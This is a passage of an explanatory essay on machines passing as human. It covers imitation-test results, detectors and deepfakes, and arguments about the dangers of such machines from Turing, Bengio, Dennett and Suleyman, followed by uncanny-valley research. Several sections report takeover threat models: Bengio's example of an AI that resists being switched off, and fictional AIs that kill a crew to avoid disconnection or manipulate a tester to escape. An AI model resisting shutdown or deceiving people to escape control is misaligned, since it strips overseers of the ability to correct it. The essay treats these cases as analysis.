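Other results in the same study suggest that general ability does help. GPT-4o, the only general-purpose system tested on all six tasks, scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on each without special training. In object detection, Detectron did very well on the usual accuracy measure and was also the best imitator in the main comparison, fooling judges 49% of the time against 35% for the runner-up. But in conversation, the older chatbot Blenderbot imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5 did.

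A weak correlation among reasonably capable systems is also compatible with a strong one across a wider range of ability. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players will score the most points, but very few short people become professionals. Similarly, a machine might need considerable general ability to pass as human in a long conversation, but benefit little from having more. Human ability stays roughly the same, so past some point the machine would just have to hide any extra knowledge.

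The chat experiments fit this picture fairly well. ELIZA never came near winning half its games, and the machines that did were all large language models that could also write code and summarise a contract. But among such models, win rates are a bad guide to ability, since adding a persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

GPT-4.5 did well in the imitation test, but benchmarks of reasoning rank models quite differently. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model got about 37% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition exam, while o3-mini, a smaller model trained to work through problems step by step, got about 87%.

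However, comparing unprompted win rates with benchmark scores isn't quite fair. Experimenters usually try to get a model's best performance on a mathematics benchmark, whereas an unprompted imitation test measures how it does with hardly any help. A fair comparison would take a few dozen models ranging from very weak to very strong, put equal effort into finding a good persona for each, and plot their win rates against their other scores. I expect the curve would rise steeply among the weak models and then flatten.

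If so, passing is a sign of general ability only in the sense that it rules out very weak machines.

### Do judges miss clues that are there?

Zhang and colleagues also drew attention for finding that "even simple AI judges" outperformed people. Their usual AI judge was a support vector machine, a statistical method much older than today's language models. A language model first converts each answer into a long list of numbers. Using labelled examples, the support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates the lists for human answers from those for machine answers, and uses it to classify new answers.

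This judge scored about 0.78 on captions without seeing the pictures, 0.81 on lists of objects, and 0.80 on eye movements. In the conversation task it scored 0.66 from single sentences, while people who could read the conversation scored 0.57. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for this judge to catch, though it was the hardest for human judges. People beat this judge only in the colour task.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the machine trained on thousands of labelled answers and the people trained on none. The researchers therefore retrained it on only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment with feedback (40 for captions and 16 for conversations). People then beat it on captions and roughly tied with it on conversations, but it still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. ChatGPT, used as a judge without any examples, was also worse than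 people at captions and better at all three vision tasks. It is therefore safer to say only that a machine trained on many examples usually beats people who have had no practice.

People might improve with practice too. To test this, Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice answer whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. Judges improved slightly, for example from 57.5% to 62% on eye movements, but the gain was not statistically significant in any task. The practice was short, and the answers came from a mixture of machines, which are probably harder to learn to recognise than a single persona. Experience with AI seems to help somewhat, because 33 AI experts recognised more of the machine answers than other judges did, though no more of the human ones.

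Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two explanations for a judge's failure: the text contains no clues, or it contains clues that the judge doesn't use properly. They had people and GPT models answer questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. An interrogator then saw one human answer and one machine answer and had to identify either the human or the machine. More than 3,800 people served as interrogators.

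The researchers trained a simple statistical model to tell human answers from machine answers using features such as length, typing mistakes and punctuation. It was 98% accurate with GPT-4 and 92.5% accurate with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers therefore still contained clues, but people had become worse at using them. On d′, a standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart, guessing scores zero. People looking for the machine scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5, while those looking for the human scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5.

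The length of GPT-4's answers had been the obvious clue. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, which left only subtler clues, such as dense punctuation and a lack of typing mistakes. People gave these too little weight.

GPT-5 was a much better interrogator than GPT-4, scoring above 2 in both versions of the task. GPT-4 did moderately well at finding the machine but scored −1.11 at finding the human, because it tended to choose the longer answer whichever one it was looking for. However, GPT-5 only had to recognise answers written by GPT-5, which may be easier for it than recognising those written by another company's model.

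Zhao and colleagues also asked interrogators to explain their choices. GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its verdicts, while people's matched theirs more closely. Anyone using such a model to decide whether an account is fake should probably trust its verdict more than the reasons it gives.

### Language models as interrogators

People usually have to judge conversations, which are harder to analyse than answers to set questions. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives a judge two transcripts from the San Diego experiment, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and asks which witness was human. The original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these 557 pairs. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. Older and smaller models did much worse, with GPT-3.5 right in 39.9%.

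The persona prompt also made these judges less accurate. Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time against machines without a persona, but only 59.0% of the time against machines with one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the human interrogators from 68.5% to 39.9%. The best language models could read a transcript at leisure and compare it with a real person's answers, but they did only a little better than chance against a machine playing a shy student.

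The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector, at 89.4%. It estimates how likely a language model would be to produce each piece of the text, and the persona made little difference to its results. But it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. ELIZA's sentences come from 1960s templates, so they lack the statistical pattern that GPTZero is built to detect, even when a person could easily see that something is wrong.

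These scores probably overstate the judges' ability. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the machines they were judging and may have been trained on text those machines wrote. The transcripts also include questions from human interrogators who were trying to expose a machine, which normal conversations lack.

Results have been much worse when language models have to ask the questions themselves. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven models from around mid-2025 each asked a single hidden witness up to ten questions. The models recognised real people in 123 of 140 tests, but they recognised machines with minimal instructions in only 3 of 49 and never recognised a machine with a detailed persona.

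The models got 88% of the people right, but they called nearly everyone human. Their detectability score, ½(123/140 + 3/49), is about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. ChatGPT asked about feelings and memories and Claude about reasoning, but according to Qubit no approach worked. The later models in the transcript tests may be better judges, but they also had a real person for comparison.

A website trying to keep out bots rarely has that advantage. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77.4% when it labeled single conversations from *Inverse Turing Bench*. If a detector with that accuracy made mistakes equally often with people and bots, then on a forum with 950 people and 50 bots it would catch about 39 of the bots and wrongly flag about 215 of the people.

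### Voices and faces

Machines have also become good at imitating voices and faces. In experiments, people usually judge a recording or a photograph and cannot question it. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues played people recordings of real voices, clones of particular speakers, and synthetic voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners called 62% of the real voices human, compared with 58% of the clones and 41% of the other synthetic voices. The clones' detectability score is therefore about 0.52.

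A voice clone also has to sound like the right person. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the person it copied to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. These listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, which people usually aren't thinking about when they answer a call that seems to be from a relative in trouble.

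Machines have been able to generate faces that pass as real for some years. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Farid showed people a mixture of real and generated faces, and 48% of the participants' judgments were right, about what guessing would achieve. A second group, who got a short lesson in common flaws in generated faces and feedback after each answer, reached 59%.

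*AI Hyperrealism* (2023), by Elizabeth Miller and colleagues, found that people judged 66% of generated white faces to be human, but only 51% of photographs of real white people, for a detectability score of about 0.43. The generated faces tended to be more average and better proportioned, and people took this as a sign that they were real. The effect was specific to white faces, probably because the program had trained mostly on pictures of white people. As with GPT-4.5 and its persona, the machine matched people's idea of a human better than many humans did. A statistical model using people's ratings of the same facial features could separate real faces from generated ones with 94% accuracy, so here too people noticed useful clues but misinterpreted them.

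### Imitating a particular person

Copying how someone thinks and writes takes much more than copying their voice, for which a few seconds of audio can be enough. Wellyanto and colleagues used a system to imitate one of the paper's authors well enough to confuse friends in a small trial. The system combined written instructions with a search through the author's old messages to find relevant examples before replying.

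The researchers had first run the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another and took turns imitating a friend. The interrogator and the real friend each earned $5 for a correct verdict, and the impostor earned $10 for a wrong one. Interrogators said they relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, so the researchers designed their machine to reproduce these.

Other attempts suggest that this is harder than the friends' results imply. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a test, also based on about ten years of one volunteer's messages, in which judges ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Current methods were far better at convincing strangers than acquaintances. Models trained directly on the messages better captured the volunteer's everyday style, while models that looked up relevant messages better captured their opinions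 and preferences.

They also cite a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would, given that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's, so they could account for roughly 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. A model with no information about the individual did only modestly worse. The twins seemed like plausible people, and a stranger would have had no way to notice that they mostly didn't match the individuals they were imitating.

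## The arguments that a machine able to pass as human is dangerous

An obvious reason to worry about machines that pass as human is that they can deceive people. A digital twin could sell a stranger a fake investment in someone's name, even if it gets that person's opinions wrong. But people feared thinking machines long before such programs existed, and Turing did not mention deception when he discussed the danger.

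### Turing on machines taking control

In his 1950 paper, Turing answered what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought most people who considered the subject felt this way, though few admitted it openly. He wrote that they like to believe humans are necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then nothing can take their place. He expected intellectuals to feel this most, since they value thinking more than other people do. He suggested that such people needed consolation, and that perhaps they should seek it in the transmigration of souls.

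The joke is a fair reply to someone who denies that machines can think, since an event isn't less likely just because it would be dreadful. But the consequences might still be dreadful, as Turing suggested on the radio the following year.

On 15 May 1951, the BBC broadcast Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", one of a series of five on the Third Programme, a highbrow station. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the station's typical audience at about 90,000 per broadcast. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had assured listeners that a computer follows its instructions blindly and without thinking. Turing told them that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments,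 they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also overtake us in theory, he said, but nobody worries about it because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC programme *The '51 Society*, that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

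Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this prediction. Jack Copeland called it comic-strip stuff in 2004, while Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, sees it partly as a warning about humanity's excessive dominance over nature and partly as a joke on people in authority. When Hartree promised that computers would automate labour and not thought, Turing answered that "the masters" were liable to be replaced too. He may have enjoyed teasing professors, but he also gave reasons for the prediction and made it in two broadcasts, so he probably thought it was at least a real possibility.

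In all of these remarks, the danger comes from machine intelligence that outgrows ours, not from the ability to pass as human itself. The imitation game is only a way to convince doubters that a machine has any intelligence, and a machine that had taken control would not need to convince them.

### HAL, the replicants and Ava

In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Arthur C. Clarke introduces the spaceship's computer, HAL, by explaining Turing's test and adding that HAL could pass it "with ease". HAL later kills all but one of the human crew, who had planned to disconnect it. As Gonçalves notes, Marvin Minsky advised Clarke and the film's director, Stanley Kubrick. HAL's victims always know they are talking to a computer. It can kill them because it controls the ship, and it could have opened the airlocks even if it had not been able to talk like a human.

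In *Blade Runner* (1982), replicants are manufactured people. They are dangerous because they are often stronger than humans and have grievances, and passing as human helps them hide from the police, who kill any they find on Earth. To identify them, an officer asks upsetting questions while a machine measures involuntary reactions, such as changes in the pupil. Twenty or thirty questions are usually enough, but Rachael, who doesn't know she is a replicant, takes more than a hundred.

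In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb comes to test Ava, a robot whose mechanical body is visible. Her maker says he wants to know whether Caleb will believe she has a mind anyway, but later admits that he is really testing whether she can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. She succeeds, leaves Caleb locked in the building, and passes as human only afterward, in a city crowd.

These stories made it easy to associate passing as human with danger, but they are poor evidence that the two go together in reality. A screenwriter needs a villain who can talk, and it is harder to build a film around a dangerous machine that can't hold a conversation, such as a faulty missile-warning system.

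### Weizenbaum's warning

Weizenbaum based his warning on watching people use ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His secretary had seen him working on the program for months and knew what it was, yet she wanted to talk to it in private.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, was alarmed that some psychiatrists thought computers could treat patients. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, who later built PARRY, and his colleagues suggested that a computer system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had supposed that helping someone with an emotional problem required the helper to recognise that person's experience. He asked how psychiatrists must see their own work if they believed a program like ELIZA could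 do it.

Joseph Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, even if computers could do them well. He thought such jobs require the respect and understanding that one person owes another. This is a moral objection, so a trial showing that a computer therapist's patients recovered faster would not fully answer it. But someone who can't get an appointment with a human therapist might reasonably care more about recovering than about this objection.

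Weizenbaum objected to what people were willing to accept from a machine. Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't remove this danger, because his secretary already knew that she was.

### The argument that passing is a sign of general ability

Turing's remarks suggest the following argument, although he never set it out in full:

1. A machine can pass as human only if it has general intelligence roughly equal to a person's.
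2. Machines with that much intelligence would soon become more intelligent than people.
3. People might not be able to control machines more intelligent than themselves.
4. Therefore, a machine that passes is a sign that people may soon lose control.

In the spring of 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He explained his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, writing that "we have passed a critical threshold" because machines could converse with people and pretend to be human.

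This argument differs from the similar one above. In the same post he wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought the likely danger over the next few years was what people might do with such tools, out of malice or without foreseeing the consequences. His main example was the manipulation of public opinion. He treated systems that are harmful despite their programmers' aims as a longer-term risk.

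By July 2023, Bengio was giving loss of control much more attention. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that science had reached the milestone Turing proposed in 1950. He said this was not human-level AI, because he thought the systems still lacked some of what reasoning requires. But the progress had surprised him. He had once expected human-level AI to take a few decades to a century, and now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades.

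To support the second premise, Bengio cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that digital machines can learn from many sources at once across connected computers and can be copied, whereas a person has one brain that ages. For the third premise, Bengio described a machine that works out that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and so resists. Turing had mentioned turning off the power as one possible way to keep machines subservient, but that might not work on such a machine. Bengio gave *2001* as an illustration of the problem and insisted that it was also sound computer science.

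People argue at length about both of these premises, but only the first premise concerns passing as human, and it is the weakest of the three. Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges without any general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had much more, but whether it passed depended on a persona prompt, and win rates are a poor guide to other abilities among fairly capable models. When Bengio described GPT-4 as a system that passed, no controlled experiment had shown this, and a newer model, GPT-4o, later lost most of its three-party games without a persona.

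A system can also be very dangerous without seeming human at all. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed one setting in a program that designs medicines, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, but an imitation test would have given no warning, because the program couldn't hold a conversation.

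Bengio told the senators that a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account might copy itself onto other computers, trade on financial markets or design a biological weapon. It could do all of these without seeming human. He also listed sending fraudulent messages, recruiting criminals and swaying an election, which would often be easier if people took the AI for a person. He then named four factors that governments could influence to reduce the risk, none of which was humanlike conversation: who has access to powerful AI, whether its goals match what people intend, how much intellectual power it has, and what it can do in the world.

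Passing would still be a useful sign of danger if dangerous systems passed much more often than harmless ones. This is harder to claim now that so many models can pass. Suppose 90 of 100 language models can pass with a suitable persona, and 5 of the 100 could help cause a catastrophe. Even if all 5 can pass, learning that a model can pass raises the chance that it is one of them only from 5% to 5.6%.

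Bengio's use of the milestone in his testimony is more defensible. When a result arrives much earlier than experts expected, they have good reason to reconsider their other forecasts, even if the result shows little about how dangerous a particular model is. The first machines to pass may show that the field is moving faster than expected, but later ones add almost nothing to that evidence.

A machine that passed on its own initiative would be much more worrying than one following instructions. Gonçalves thinks that today's language models pass the test in that they prove Turing's point about learning machines, but he doesn't think this shows that they can deliberately impersonate anyone. Turing's machines were supposed to learn how to deceive an observer when they needed to, whereas people had to tell GPT-4.5 how to behave. A model that decided for itself to pose as a person, and worked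 out how, would show that it could plan and conceal its aims. Those abilities matter much more to the third premise than the ability to use slang.

### The argument that passing is a power to deceive

A swindler doesn't need a machine with general intelligence. This argument is about what people can do with a convincing imitation:

1. People tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and to trust it accordingly.
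2. A machine that passes can exploit this tendency in millions of conversations at once, for whoever controls it.
3. Whoever controls it can use it to take people's money, influence their votes and gain power over them.
4. Therefore, the ability to pass is dangerous in itself.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, 2023). He used "counterfeit people" to mean AI systems that companies or criminals pass off as real people. He called them the most dangerous artifacts in human history and wanted governments to ban them.

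Dennett supported the first premise with his own philosophy. Since the 1970s he had written about the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. People playing against a chess computer, for example, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, rather than trying to work out what its circuits will do next, and this usually works. Dennett thought that fluent conversation triggers the same habit, that even experts find the habit almost impossible to resist, and that many people then treat the machine as a person.

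The historian Yuval Noah Harari had made a similar argument in *The Economist* a few weeks earlier. He was especially worried about intimacy, because a friend can change someone's mind more easily than an article can, and a machine can act as a friend to millions of people without feeling anything for them. He wrote that it is pointless to spend hours trying to change a bot's political opinions, while the bot may be learning how to change yours. He thought it would be the end of democracy if people could no longer tell whether they were talking to a human.

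Dennett added that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He meant that they can evolve through copying and selection, without anyone intending the result. If companies copy the chatbots that hold people's attention best and drop the others, the chatbots will get better at holding attention. But this doesn't depend on their passing as human, since computer viruses, which don't talk, also spread by copying.

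Several critics pointed out that deception doesn't require convincing machines. One commenter on *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schliesser's reply to Dennett, observed that human fraudsters already manipulate lonely people on dating apps and human broadcasters already lie about politics. He thought that people with good judgment would see through the machines as they see through the humans, and that everyone else was already being fooled. On this view, AI makes fraud slightly more efficient.

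A machine that can pass as human could make some unprofitable frauds profitable. Suppose that a swindler pays someone $5 to hold each conversation and that one conversation in 500 brings in $1,000. Each success costs $2,500, so the fraud loses money. If a machine can hold the same conversations for five cents each, a success costs $25 and the fraud becomes very profitable. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used similar reasoning to explain why some email swindlers tell absurd stories. These stories immediately put off people who would eventually become suspicious, so the swindler doesn't waste time answering them. A swindler with a machine to do the answering could pursue the sceptics as well.

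Another commenter on Schliesser's essay noted that a counterfeit person can't turn up for a date or speak at a school board meeting. A reader replied that school boards had moved their meetings online during the pandemic. Schliesser observed that politicians still vote in person and that digital life isn't the whole of civilisation. The need to appear in person limits the damage, but someone deceived by a counterfeit romantic partner may send money before the two are due to meet.

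Schliesser also disputed Dennett's claim that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He thought no large society had ever met this ideal, and that parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials make up imperfectly for what voters don't know. Powerful people have long controlled much of the public's attention. He is right that democracy can survive a good deal of ignorance, but it doesn't follow that it could survive any amount of manipulation, particularly if the newspapers and interest groups that are supposed to correct mistakes can't tell which letters come from real people.

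The most careful reconstruction of Dennett's case is probably *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, by the philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher points out that the case works only if the harmful uses of person-like AI will outweigh the good ones, such as patient tutoring for people who can't afford a tutor, and that Dennett never defends this assumption. He also thinks that many kinds of AI threaten freedom, and that seeming human isn't the main reason they do. The program that chooses the posts in someone's news feed, for example, has a great deal of control over that person's attention without seeming human.

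Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if it is useful enough to treat it as though it does, so some readers thought he had no right to call a sophisticated chatbot counterfeit. Danaher and several commenters at Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reply that Dennett never thought having beliefs was enough to make something a person. On his theory, even a thermostat has beliefs to a very small degree, and nobody considers it a person. Danaher adds that calling the machines real people would do little to calm Dennett's fears, because a large army of obedient real people would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

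So Dennett and Harari have the stronger argument about fraud, and probably about political persuasion in private conversations, where it matters a lot who people think they are talking to. But they have not shown that passing as human is the main way AI could damage democracy. Their case also depends on human deceivers at nearly every step, much as Bengio's threshold does, and it could hold even if machines never became much more intelligent than they are now.

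### The argument that fakes destroy trust

Dennett thought counterfeit people would do harm even if they fooled nobody. He imagined a time when people have learned reliable ways to expose them, and asked how you would like it if your friends and family tested you with trick questions every time you talked to them online. Harari ended his essay by telling readers that a human had generated the text, and then asking "Or has it?" The argument runs roughly as follows:

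1. People deal with strangers because they can usually assume that the strangers are real.
2. If convincing fakes are common, nobody can assume this, even about the strangers who are real.
3. People must then either check everyone or stop dealing with strangers, and both are costly.
4. Therefore, convincing fakes harm everybody, including people they never fool.

A small proportion of fakes can be enough. Suppose that answering a message from a genuine stranger is worth $10 to you on average, and that answering a fake costs you $990. If a share $q$ of the messages are fake, it makes sense to answer only while

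$$10(1-q) > 990q,$$

or while $q$ is below 1%. At 2%, you should ignore every stranger, although 98 out of 100 are genuine and would have done you some good. The genuine strangers lose too, and they have done nothing wrong.

The result changes if checking is cheap. With a perfect test that costs $2, you gain $10 from each genuine stranger and lose nothing to the fakes, so testing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 80% of messages are fake. The argument is therefore strong when mistakes are expensive and checks are slow or unreliable, but weak when a quick phone call would settle the matter. If the argument is right, trust should also last longer among friends than among strangers, because friends can ask questions that only the real person could answer.

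Dennett compared machines that pass as human to counterfeit money. He wrote that societies have always punished forgers severely because forgery undermines the trust society depends on. Most people accept a $20 bill without examining it because the authorities have made good forgeries difficult and expensive. He hoped the authorities could make counterfeit people equally rare by putting hidden marks in what the machines produce.

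Schliesser doubts that false money did great harm to society. In his view, it mostly hurt the ruler, who needed to control the currency in which he collected taxes and paid his debts, and it sometimes helped trade where gold and silver coins were scarce. Governments stopped executing forgers once power had shifted to parliaments in the nineteenth century.

Tim Worstall, commenting on the essay, distinguished two crimes that Dennett had treated as one. One forger makes coins from cheap metal, so anyone who accepts them loses, and people begin to distrust coins in general. Another uses the proper amount of gold but bypasses the royal mint. His coins are as good as the king's, so only the king loses, because he misses the share of the metal he took for running the mint.

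This distinction is more useful than either Dennett or his critics made it. The comparison with counterfeit money works only where people need the other party to be a person. Someone who asks a machine posing as a clerk about a train ticket only needs a correct answer. But a person who spends a year confiding in an online friend who doesn't exist has been given a counterfeit, because the friendship's value depended on there being another person in it. The same is true of a petition signed by invented citizens.

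Danaher used Worstall's distinction to ask what Dennett's motives might have been. If kings punished forgers to protect their power, academics might denounce counterfeit people for a similar reason. Some early studies found that AI assistants helped less skilled workers most and highly skilled ones hardly at all, which would reduce the advantage of people who write and reason for a living. Turing had likewise expected intellectuals to be the most reluctant to accept thinking machines.

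Danaher also suggests a more personal motive. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had helped train a version of GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked both the program and Dennett ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett could pick out his answers more often than chance, but they sometimes mistook the program's answers for his.

Danaher admits that these are guesses, and even a selfish motive would not make Dennett wrong. Danaher also concedes that his speculation does not refute Dennett's fears about manipulation.

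Schliesser, who had read Dennett's essay in draft, raised a political objection that is harder to dismiss. He agreed that societies need laws and tools against machines that companies design to fool people, but he feared that governments would overreact. A society determined to exclude every counterfeit person might require everybody to prove who they are before they speak, which he thought would destroy much of the openness that makes trust worth having. He mentioned *Blade Runner*, in which the police test people to see whether they are allowed to live.

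He accepts that the fakes are a problem, so his objection doesn't refute the argument about trust. But anyone who uses that argument to justify a policy has to count the damage done by the checks. A system that demands identification can't easily distinguish a dissident who writes under a false name from a fraudster who runs a thousand invented accounts.

### Suleyman and machines that seem conscious

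In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, published an essay about a danger that would remain even if every machine were clearly labelled. He called it "seemingly conscious AI", a system that would talk fluently, remember past conversations with a user, have a consistent and sympathetic personality, claim to have experiences, and appear to want things for itself. Suleyman thought developers could build one within two or three years, mostly with existing methods.

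Suleyman feared that many users, though they knew they were talking to a machine, would come to believe that it could suffer and would campaign for it to have rights, protection and even citizenship. He expected this to create bitter political divisions and to distract people from the welfare of humans and animals. He wanted companies to build AI that is useful to people without pretending to be a person.

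Caleb is in this position for most of *Ex Machina*, and Weizenbaum's secretary was in a milder version of it. Schliesser mentions a Google engineer who became convinced that one of his company's chatbots was sentient. The engineer was testing the program as part of his job, so nobody had deceived him about what it was.

Suleyman's argument assumes that these machines would not be conscious. He said there was no evidence that present systems are, but the usual signs of feeling are unreliable in a language model, so it is difficult to be sure either way. His proposed rule that developers must train machines to deny having feelings would protect people from wrongly believing that a machine is conscious. But if some future system could suffer, the people campaigning for it would be right, and the rule would help to hide its suffering.

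## Experiments and surveys on why humanlike machines feel threatening

Dennett and Suleyman worried about what humanlike machines might do to society, but many people dislike such machines on sight. Psychologists have tested several explanations for this dislike, mostly with robots. They change how a machine looks or what people believe about it, then ask those people how they feel.

### Mori's curve

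The best-known explanation began as advice to engineers. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), an essay first published in Japanese in 1970, graphs people's affinity for a thing against its human likeness. A factory robot sits near the origin because it doesn't look human and hardly anyone warms to it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first peak. As likeness increases past that peak, affinity drops below zero into the uncanny valley, then rises to its highest point for a healthy person.

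Mori put a realistic artificial hand, with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, near the bottom of the valley. Someone who shakes it and finds it cold and limp gets a fright. He thought movement made the hills higher and the valley deeper, so a walking corpse is more unpleasant than a still one. He suggested that this unease is part of an instinct for self-preservation, and advised designers to aim for the first hill rather than risk the valley.

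Mori, a robotics professor, had some good examples of the uncanny valley but no measurements. *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (Stein and MacDorman, 2024) describes the valley as a guideline for designers that he never intended as a scientific theory. The English name came later, first appearing in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012).

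The artificial hand is a slightly awkward example for him because appearance alone can't explain why it becomes eerie. It looks real at first and becomes eerie when the other person realises that it isn't, though its appearance hasn't changed. *Beware Emotional Robots* (2017), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, gives a similar example from the film *Rogue One*, which used a computer-generated face for a character whose original actor had died. Some viewers who knew this thought he looked slightly unnatural.

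### What the meta-analyses found

*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2022), by Alexander Diel, Sarah Weigelt and Karl MacDorman, combined 247 results from 72 studies. On average, things that were supposed to be uncanny scored about one standard deviation worse than the things they were compared with, a large effect in psychology. Distorted faces produced the largest differences. This makes the average harder to interpret, because people may dislike a face with enormous eyes even if it has nothing to do with machines.

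In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Martina Mara, Markus Appel and Timo Gnambs (2022) combined 49 studies that used only robots, with 3,556 participants in total. They found good evidence for Mori's first hill, where people like robots more as they go from barely to moderately humanlike. But too few studies had used very humanlike robots to show whether liking then fell. The valley therefore has much better support for pictures of faces than for robots that people might meet.

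Most explanations concern how a machine looks or moves. Realistic eyes may clash with a doll-like nose (an example from Wang, 2020), or a lifelike robot may move jerkily, which the viewer's brain did not predict. In a typed conversation, a chatbot can unsettle people only through what it writes and what they believe about it, so experiments on belief are more relevant to the imitation test.

### Machines that feel

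Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that humanlike robots are unnerving because they seem to have minds, and in particular to feel. People judge minds separately on "experience," the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, and "agency," the capacity to plan and control oneself. People readily credit machines with some agency but expect them to have no experience.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, first showed a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a child-sized robot, to 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half saw its humanlike face, and half saw it from behind, where only wires and electrical parts were visible. Unease was low in both groups, but higher among those who saw the face, at 1.77 compared with 1.32 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Those who saw the face also credited the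 robot with more capacity to feel (1.71 against 1.30), but not with more capacity to plan.

The next experiment did not show a face. Forty-five people read about an imaginary supercomputer, the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could plan ahead and act on its own, and another that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the more powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and act on its own, and 3.27 for the one with feelings.

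Gray and Wegner then reversed the idea and described a man who lacked a mental capacity. Among 44 participants, unease averaged 1.88 for a normal man, 1.98 for one who could not plan or set goals, and 2.88 for one who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The researchers concluded that people are disturbed when something violates their expectations about what can feel. Ten years before ChatGPT, they also predicted that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving.

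The supercomputer result is very large for such a small experiment, but it may have another explanation. A hungry, frightened computer might want something or be suffering, and either is a sensible reason for unease. A mildly contented computer would have been a useful comparison.

Later experiments found a less clear division between feeling and planning. In four online experiments reported in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues had people read about a new generation of robots. Participants found robots that could feel eerier than robots that could plan, as Gray and Wegner would expect, but they also found robots that could plan eerier than robots without minds. *Mind reading machines* reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which robots that could detect people's thoughts seemed eerier than robots that could detect their emotions. Fear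 for one's privacy explains this result better than a violated expectation about robots' feelings does.

The evidence on where the unease comes from is also mixed. In *Creepiness creeps in* (2019), Kimberly Brink, Gray and Henry Wellman showed 240 children and teenagers either a humanlike or a machinelike robot. Those older than about nine found the humanlike one creepier, but younger children did not. This suggests that the unease develops only after people learn what machines are supposed to be like. If so, growing up with talking machines might prevent it. But Gray and Wegner mention evidence of an uncanny valley in monkeys, which presumably haven't learned what robots should be like. Odd faces and odd minds may cause separate reactions.

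### The same conversation with a different speaker

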